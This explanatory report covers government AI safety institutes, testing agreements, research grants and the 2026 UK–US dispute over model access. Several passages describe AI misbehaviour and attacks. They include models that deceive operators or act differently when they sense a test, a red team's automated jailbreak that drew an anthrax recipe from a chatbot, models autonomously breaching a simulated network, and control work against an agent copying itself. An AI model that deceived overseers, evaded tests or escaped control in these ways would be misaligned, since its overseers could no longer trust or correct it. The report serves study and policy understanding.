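# How governments fund and coordinate AI safety research outside regulation

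## What can a government do about AI safety without regulating it?

AI safety research is work to measure, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It covers both misuse, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon, and loss of human control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Until 2023, most testing of the most capable models took place inside the companies that built them. Governments have since opened their own laboratories. They also pay outside researchers, help write standards, put safety terms into contracts and make agreements with one another, mostly without passing laws that bind the companies.

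In this report, regulation means binding rules on developers, backed by a penalty or by the power to keep a product off the market. Developers are the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union's AI Act is an example of regulation. An agreement that lets a government laboratory test a company's newest model is not regulation, because the company can decline and still sell its products. A few arrangements are hard to classify.

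### Five instruments

A government's most visible option is to run its own laboratory, usually called an AI safety institute even if its official name is different. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that each is a technical institution inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has over 100 technical staff. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency.

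A government can also pay others to do the research. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on priorities in AI reliability and security, counted a problem as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. It recommends that the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation consider funding the most promising areas directly. For important problems that did not meet this standard, such as supply chain security, it suggests that larger and longer public investment may be justified.

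Voluntary standards are published specifications or practices that nobody must follow unless a contract or a law refers to them. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST says the American centre's duties include helping industry develop such standards and making voluntary testing agreements with developers.

A government can also influence AI companies as a customer, because it can take its money elsewhere. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended procurement, along with transparency, liability and insurance policies, to give companies a commercial reason to care about safety. International agreements mostly commit governments to sharing methods and results. In May 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good testing practice and share research findings.

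| Instrument | What the state offers | What it asks | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Expert testing, and private notice of the flaws it finds | Access to models, ideally before release | No penalty; the laboratory can still test whatever is on public sale |
| Research grants | Money, sometimes computing power | Research that others can use | The money goes to someone else |
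| Voluntary standards | A common method, and a part in writing it | Staff time, then adoption | Nothing, until a contract or law refers to the standard |
| Purchasing conditions | Government business | Contract terms on safety, security or testing | It loses the sale and keeps its other customers |
| International agreements | Shared findings and compatible tests | Cooperation from other states, and sometimes matching promises from companies | Embarrassment at most, since the parties are usually governments |

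Purchasing terms give a government much more leverage over a developer than grants do. A developer that rejects the terms loses revenue and perhaps a reference customer, whereas a grant is small relative to its budget.

### How the first institutes began

In March 2023 the British government said it would divide responsibility for AI among its existing regulators. Two months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reports that they discussed risks from disinformation to existential threats, and voluntary measures the companies were considering. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak asked why the three had signed a declaration ranking the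 dangers of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Each agreed to let a month-old government task force, modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit, examine his company's models before release. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, Sunak made the task force permanent as the AI Safety Institute. He told the delegates that, until then, only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

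The United States announced an institute the same month and Japan established one in February 2024. By November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven besides Britain's. The other five were in Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. Australia opened one in 2026. Their funding is very unequal. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported £360 million in government backing for the British institute and about $10 million for the American centre for the year, though the British figure probably covers several years. Both bodies have changed their names since 2023, the American one twice. Its current name includes "Super Intelligence", a term the Trump administration uses for all AI.

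### What an evaluation is

The institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop harmful use.

The three kinds of test cover capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. To measure a capability, UK AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster, The New York Times reported in May 2026. To test safeguards, the institute's staff act as attackers, which is called red-teaming. The newspaper's reporter watched four of them ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot declined, but they then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list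 of materials and a recipe. Tests of behaviour examine what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave, such as whether it deceives its operators or acts differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

That last possibility makes all the other results less reliable. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to tell test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. They also warned that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low, since the outcome depends on who is in the team, how many rounds of attack they attempt and what tools the model has. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests in general cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. An evaluation is therefore much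 better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. The British government accepted this from the start. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that it would not designate any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

### Why a state might pay

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. Published safety findings fit this definition fairly well. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little safety as a result, because a company pays the whole cost but cannot capture the whole benefit. In an invented example, a method for detecting deceptive models costs £10 million to develop and would save each of five developers £4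 million. Together they would save £20 million, but any one of them that paid for the method alone would lose £6 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to develop it.

The argument is weaker for work that a company can keep to itself, or that mainly spares it embarrassment over its own product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a model that separates some of these incentives. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms. It first decides how much safety training to give the model and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms add safety training of their own, and then compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

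*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how much imperfect training adds, and β is how quickly more data reduces that addition. Extra training by the supplier lowers this cost for every firm at once. The supplier gets back only what it can win in the fee negotiations, and so may spend less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition among the firms generally works the other way, pushing their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profits.

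Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as toxic language or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. It also does not show that grants work better than law. In the model, a legal minimum level of safety also raises investment, although a strict minimum cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

Exploratory research also has to be funded long before anyone knows whether it will succeed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that there is probably too little such research, because of these upfront costs and because rivals share the benefits, and that public grants "remain essential". It also offers an alternative. If the law made developers insure themselves through a mutual company that they jointly owned, they would in effect be paying into a common research fund.

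The case for a state laboratory rather than a grant rests more on access to classified knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen would really help an attacker, a tester has to know what good advice looks like, and some of that knowledge is classified. Only governments can run evaluations where the answer itself is secret. In 2023 the UK government made the broader claim that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these need very sensitive knowledge. That is too strong for the whole field, since companies and outside specialists also test for cyber and biological risks.

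Officials also need people who understand the technology before they can judge any rule, including a proposal to have none. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* connects the first institutes with the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easiest to steer early, when little is known about its effects, and hardest to steer once those effects are clear. A government laboratory gives officials information about those effects sooner, but it has to compete for staff with the industry it studies. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, and many of its staff gave up packages worth millions to work there.

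### Where safety research and capability research overlap

Capabilities research aims to make models do more, or do it faster and more cheaply. Safety research aims to find out what harm models might do and how to prevent it. A bigger training run or a test of bioweapons knowledge is easy to classify, but some work falls into both categories. For example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers so that the models refuse dangerous requests, and the same technique made chatbots better at following instructions and so easier to sell. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "entanglement" to describe how some safety measures advance capabilities and others don't work without advanced capabilities.

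Testing raises the same difficulty, because the methods evaluators develop to draw out a model's full ability and learn the worst it can do could also help an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as being of mutual interest to rivals, but says methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. This complicates the public-good argument for government funding, because a public funder should not publish some of the findings that would help everyone.

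### Objections

Public money may replace company money. If a developer would have paid for a piece of research anyway, a grant for it slightly raises the developer's profits without improving safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which kinds of safety research companies have reason to pursue, which can help other funders see where their money might duplicate company spending. UK AISI's founding paper similarly directed the institute to concentrate on work that industry and academia could not or did not take up.

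Most of the evidence on what public research funding achieves comes from other fields. In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, the advocacy group ARI cites the National Institutes of Health, whose spending on medical research increased the number of patents without crowding out private investment. ARI is campaigning for a bill to fund AI research, and its comparison with medicine is loose. Private money flows into medicine because drug companies can patent and sell what they build on public discoveries, whereas much safety research produces a warning or a test that nobody can sell.

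A government can also tie its funding to what companies spend. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers choose which safety projects to support and that the government top up each one using a formula called quadratic finance. Each project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four companies gave £1 million each, the project would receive £16 million, including £12 million from the government. If one company gave £4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula directs more public money to research that several rivals support, but it needs safeguards against companies that collude to fund each other's projects or pose as several contributors.

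The other objection, a political one, is that voluntary work may delay a law that is needed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", meaning that it could watch for risks but had not given itself the power to prevent them. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie reports that people have argued against new British legislation because UK AISI already provides the protection. He rejects this argument because UK AISI cannot compel a company to engage with it or to fix what it finds. But the fact that people make the argument is some evidence that voluntary work may delay legislation.

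It is harder to show that the institute caused the delay. Britain had chosen its light approach before the institute existed, and the European Union's AI Office handles both evaluation and regulation. Fox (2025) instead starts from political inaction, arguing in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that where lawmakers will not act, a government can at least pay for alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make systems reliably do what people intend. The government would then have more research to draw on when a serious incident changes minds.

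British critics now want statutory regulation as well as a government testing laboratory. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November, lists gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to stop a model. Three years after Bletchley, UK AISI still needs developers' consent to access unreleased models.

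## How do government laboratories test models they cannot demand?

The American centre, like UK AISI, relies on companies agreeing to have their models tested. Both have examined some of the most capable models before their public release. Their access depends on developers finding the arrangement worthwhile. It also depends on the government of the country where those developers are based, as British officials learned in September 2026.

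### Two laboratories inside government

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Because it is an ordinary part of a ministry, ministers can rename it, redirect it or change its budget without passing a law. It has more day-to-day freedom than this suggests. It says its structure lets it "operate like a startup", with substantial computing resources and senior staff who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other staff came from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete was in charge by September.

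People who understand these models well have often worked for or invested in the companies that make them. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, invested early in Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining the institute. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic had been worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale an "expensive" choice but the right one.

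Salaries account for only a small part of the institute's reported £360 million. A hundred people at the £145,000 pay ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year, so even over several years most of the money must go on other things, such as computing and grants to outside researchers.

The institute's teams study cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and how AI can influence people. In an experiment published in *Science*, they measured how chatbots persuade and found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Other staff try to break companies' safeguards. The institute also works on alignment and on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it were working against its operators.

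The American centre belongs to NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and NIST directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate does not mention persuasion or loss of control.

The US centre has several tasks that UK AISI does not list. It assesses foreign AI systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave, and for other covert influence by rival governments. It tracks how widely foreign systems are used and how the United States compares with its competitors. It also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. The centre is therefore both a tester of American companies and, in a sense, their advocate. This may make the companies more willing to cooperate,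 but it also gives outsiders a reason to question how freely the centre would publish unfavourable findings about an American model.

The centre's funding for 2026, about $10 million, is small for this work. The figure probably understates the resources behind its tests, because staff from other agencies take part in them. The centre coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.

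### What each side gets

A developer that shares a model gains testers who may know things its own staff do not, including classified information about weapons, and it receives the results privately. In spring 2026, the British red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his staff find and then report back. A favourable or consistent result from a government laboratory can also support a company's claims about its product.

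The company gives up little control in return. It chooses which models to share, still decides whether to release them, and does not have to explain how it made them. UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, so they can observe what a model does in tests but cannot inspect its training data to find out why, or to check whether the data includes similar tests.

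Access benefits the government mainly by giving it time. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

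In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) cite the science department's annual accounts and credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release. It is harder to establish whether the companies fixed them. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, and some of the findings would be dangerous to publish, but it also means that outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

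If a developer refuses, the institute can test models that are already available. Some of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without permission. Both laboratories have tested one, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. UK AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of the leading closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The two open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

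If that gap holds, models that anyone can download will match a new closed model's capabilities four to seven months after its release. Early access therefore gives the institute roughly that much warning, which a laboratory that had to wait for the open version would lose. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and the gap is narrowing.

A laboratory's other fallback is to buy access to a closed model like any other customer, but the version on public sale is less useful for testing because its safeguards are switched on. If the model fails to plan an attack, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacked the ability or refused. To find out, the tester needs a version that does not refuse, which the developer has little reason to give an ordinary customer.

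### The American agreements

The United States has put more of its arrangement with AI companies in writing. On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government staff can evaluate the models before and after release and do research with the companies.

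Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can tell inability from refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters most when the tests concern weapons. Since the centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, other agencies presumably lead the classified ones.

Those agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across government convened by the centre. Taskforce members may join evaluations and regularly give feedback on them. The centre is too small to employ an expert on every kind of weapon, but it can borrow them through the taskforce. The taskforce also gives developers one point of contact, so they don't have to negotiate with each agency separately.

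By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the companies had not released. NIST did not break the number down. It said the agreements covered testing before release, assessment after release and other research, so the total may include many tests of models already on sale. Readers cannot tell from the total how many developers took part or how thorough each test was.

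The new agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre renegotiated to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms of access can therefore change with the government, even when the law stays the same. The agreements' stated purposes include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of the international AI competition. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing period, no penalty for a company that stops sharing, and no requirement to delay a release because of what testers find.

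UK AISI has memoranda of understanding with developers, which record what the parties intend to do, usually without binding them in law. One that covers research expanded the institute's partnership with Google DeepMind. The institute also tells prospective recruits that they will have "priority access to top models". That access depends on promises that three chief executives made in Downing Street in 2023, and on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the goodwill of the companies. They add that only legislation could change this.

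The American agreements are more explicit than the British ones about testing before release, but neither government has a way to enforce its agreements. The main difference is political, because the most important companies are American and find it harder to refuse a request from the US government than one from the British government.

### One evaluation from access to report

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published one of its most detailed results, from a test of whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help.

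The institute calls such a simulation a cyber range. A model in a range has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails, which makes this a more realistic test than a list of questions about hacking. In earlier ranges, the institute had left a weak route for models to find. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which represented a small and weakly defended network.

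Its successor, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. This time the builders planted no route in, so any way in would be one they had not intended.

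OpenAI then gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The institute tested it from 10 to 13 November, along with two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had no login details or internet access.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
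| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was more than 15 hours, so the institute must have run several at once to fit twelve runs into four days.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that a model always succeeds. Suppose that it has the same chance *p* of success in every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of twelve successes in a row is then

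*p*¹²

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.78. The result is therefore hard to square with a true success rate much below 78%, though easy to square with 90%. For an attacker who can try again for the price of a restaurant meal, the difference hardly matters.

How the models succeeded also surprised the institute. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen any model do in its ranges before. De Zoete wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

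The test also had weaknesses. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they began like an intruder who already has a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, which suggests that this head start did not make the range easy, although the institute thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

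The Zero Energy network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice in a real company. The network was also smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The AI Security Institute warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, with their safeguards on.

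Most of these limits concern what the models could do to a real company today. The institute regards the result as a minimum measure of the models' underlying ability, since a model that passes a test may be capable of more. It concluded that the findings support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety policy. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

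On 17 November, four days after the British testing ended, OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2, which included the Critical rating. The institute published its public report two weeks later. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. It is not clear how much of this OpenAI would have done without the British tests.

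Another problem for the institute is that the range took five months to build, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it. The twelve runs used about $2,000 of computing at the median cost. A test that strong models always pass can still be used to compare their speed and cost, but no longer to find out which of them could beat a harder target. The institute plans a new version that will separately test models starting outside the network and inside it. It also intends to test other companies' models, which will require those companies' consent.

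### How Britain lost access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 around the start of September without submitting it to UK AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 9 September 2026), which drew on the Financial Times. Anthropic built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences and offered it only to vetted users through what it calls trusted access programmes.

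The institute's British testers could not use their usual fallback of buying access like other customers, because Mythos 5.1 was not on public sale. Companies are most likely to restrict a model this way when they think it is dangerous, so a laboratory without legal powers may be unable to test the models it most wants to examine.

Anthropic did not say why it left the institute out. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI was still collaborating closely with companies, including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future. OpenAI was still cooperating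 at that point, and the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the request the institute's second blow that month.

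A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models back from British testers. The first was that the developers are American companies and the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The second, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners.

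The security reason makes some sense for a model that can find new ways into a well-defended network, since a government might want to check its own systems for weaknesses first. But it supports a short delay better than a long one, and sharing a model with an allied government's laboratory is much less risky than releasing it. The claim about existing policy is harder to assess. UK AISI tested Mythos in April and Astra in September, which fits the policy only if American officials had finished reviewing each model first.

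It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that it did. The press reported the decision about two weeks before it reported the request, but the White House may have made the request some time before Politico learned of it. Anthropic's remark about working with the US government fits that explanation. So does its experience over the summer, when the Commerce Department imposed an export ban on an earlier generation of the model and later allowed access again, which gave Anthropic good reason to see a government request as hard to refuse.

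The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times the following day, American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, so the Reuters story does not include the administration's own reason for the change.

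Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. That figure describes the public dispute better than the loss of access, because UK AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for about three weeks when Politico published its story. Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times reported that the institute received that model after the White House reversed its position. OpenAI, at least, resumed sharing models before release, since it provided GPT-6.2 Astra for the tests in November.

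A British law that compelled developers to share their models would not fully protect the institute from another interruption. It could overcome a company's reluctance, but a company under an American export ban would have to break one country's law or stop selling in Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute rely less on early access and expand work that needs no one's permission. Their main example is Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers already use, including some in the United States. They also suggest that the institute help set the requirements for British testing firms that want to check AI used in critical infrastructure. Both kinds of work would give the institute influence over how others test models, but would not show it what an unreleased model can do.

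## Who pays for outside safety research, and how much?

A government can pay outside researchers to study how to make models safer, even if it cannot demand access to new models. UK AISI does this mainly through the Alignment Project, an international fund that it launched in July 2025 and leads. The money comes from several governments, as well as philanthropies, investors, and companies whose models the institute tests.

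### From application to final report

In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asked applicants two questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, which is the problem of control. A project might, for example, build a monitor that stops a coding agent from copying itself to another server. The second is how to design systems that do not try to carry out such actions, which is alignment in the narrow sense.

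Any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team anywhere could apply. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a two-stage process. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped it write a full proposal and budget. A separate panel assessed the result, which was sensible because the sponsors were badly placed to judge proposals they had helped to improve.

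Winners sign a grant agreement, and the terms are standard and non-negotiable for projects that the British government funds. Most projects should last between six months and two years. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects public money, but a small non-profit will find it harder than a university to cover salaries until the first payment.

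Some teams also receive cloud computing credits to run experiments. Amazon Web Services (AWS) promised up to £5 million of these at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute can also assign an alignment researcher to advise a project throughout.

When the work ends, the team submits a final report, and the institute checks whether the team achieved what it agreed to. Applicants have to explain how they will share their findings, but the guidance doesn't require them to publish, so any such requirement would have to come from the grant agreement. This weakens the public-good argument for these grants, which depends on other people being able to use the results.

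### What the first round paid for

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7.5%. About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant. The institute rejected most applicants on the short form, and its timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, which is not long for 800 applications even if staff began reading early.

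By the time the institute announced the awards in February 2026, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was

£27 million / 60 = £450,000

The average cash grant may have been lower, because the £27 million may include the £5 million in AWS credits. If it includes all of them, the cash comes to £22 million, or about £367,000 a project.

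The institute described three of the projects, which have little in common. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. The system also tracks the source and trustworthiness of its information, which should help it separate fact from opinion.

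Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what happens when its designers choose what it remembers and forgets. Older economic theory barely covers such choices, because an employer cannot make a human employee forget a conversation.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

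The Stanford project will also examine whether a change to the model's design can make training faster and improve performance, which every developer would want for commercial reasons. This is a small example of how safety research overlaps with capability research, and a public fund for alignment can hardly avoid paying for some work that does both.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the fund would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had changed its plans. It said on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. It gave no reason there for the change, but expected to run other academic grant programmes.

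The second round therefore missed its summer opening and had awarded nothing by then. This delay hurts a young field. Grants last one year by default, which is long enough to finish an experiment but not to build a research group, and a scientist who leaves another subject for alignment needs some prospect of a second grant. The institute had said that the number and range of applications made it optimistic about the field, but it rejected more than nine in ten of them.

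### Smaller grants and bigger budgets

The AI Security Institute's two older programmes are much smaller. Its first, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funds research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Raywood's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 a project for work on subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems. At those sizes the money would cover between 25 and 100 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says applicants should propose research that would not happen without the funding, which directly addresses the worry that public money merely replaces private money. The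 Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test, although it is the programme with large companies among its funders.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, contributes to the Alignment Project and runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said at the Alignment Project's launch that the agency hoped to cooperate on "mathematically rigorous" assurances about advanced systems. Such assurances would go further than tests, which cannot show that a system is safe.

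Budgets for general AI research are far larger than any of these, and people sometimes cite them as if they were safety funding. DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* describes a four-year, £1.6 billion AI strategy at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British funder of science. The first round of the Alignment Project equals less than 2% of that sum. The strategy includes up to £60 million for two new laboratories, which aim to make AI cheaper, more reliable and easier to use. Reliability overlaps with safety, but lowering the cost of AI doesn't make it safer.

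The American figures are even harder to interpret. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's spending at more than $700 million a year, which covers fundamental AI research, the use of AI in other sciences, and studies of its economic and social effects. Some of this work probably bears on safety, but the total doesn't show how much. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Energy Department's national laboratories also study the security of AI systems, but the money comes from defence and nuclear budgets that pay for much else. Anyone who wants an American total for safety research would have to sort the awards one by one.

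### The British package of October 2026

In October 2026 the British government announced much larger sums. John Healey, the chancellor, made AI a theme of his first Budget, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out most of the plans on 24 October, four days before his speech. The items with a published price are these:

| Item | £ million | What it pays for |
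|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and responding to them |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Using AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments |
| Other biosecurity | 65 | Surveillance of priority pathogens, and medical countermeasures |
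| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find security weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents for cyber defence, including £25 million for British innovators |
| Cyber security in public services | 24 | Protection for hospitals, schools and councils |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investment in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | 60 | Research and development contracts |
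| Local partnerships | 30 | Help for businesses, and AI skills for workers |
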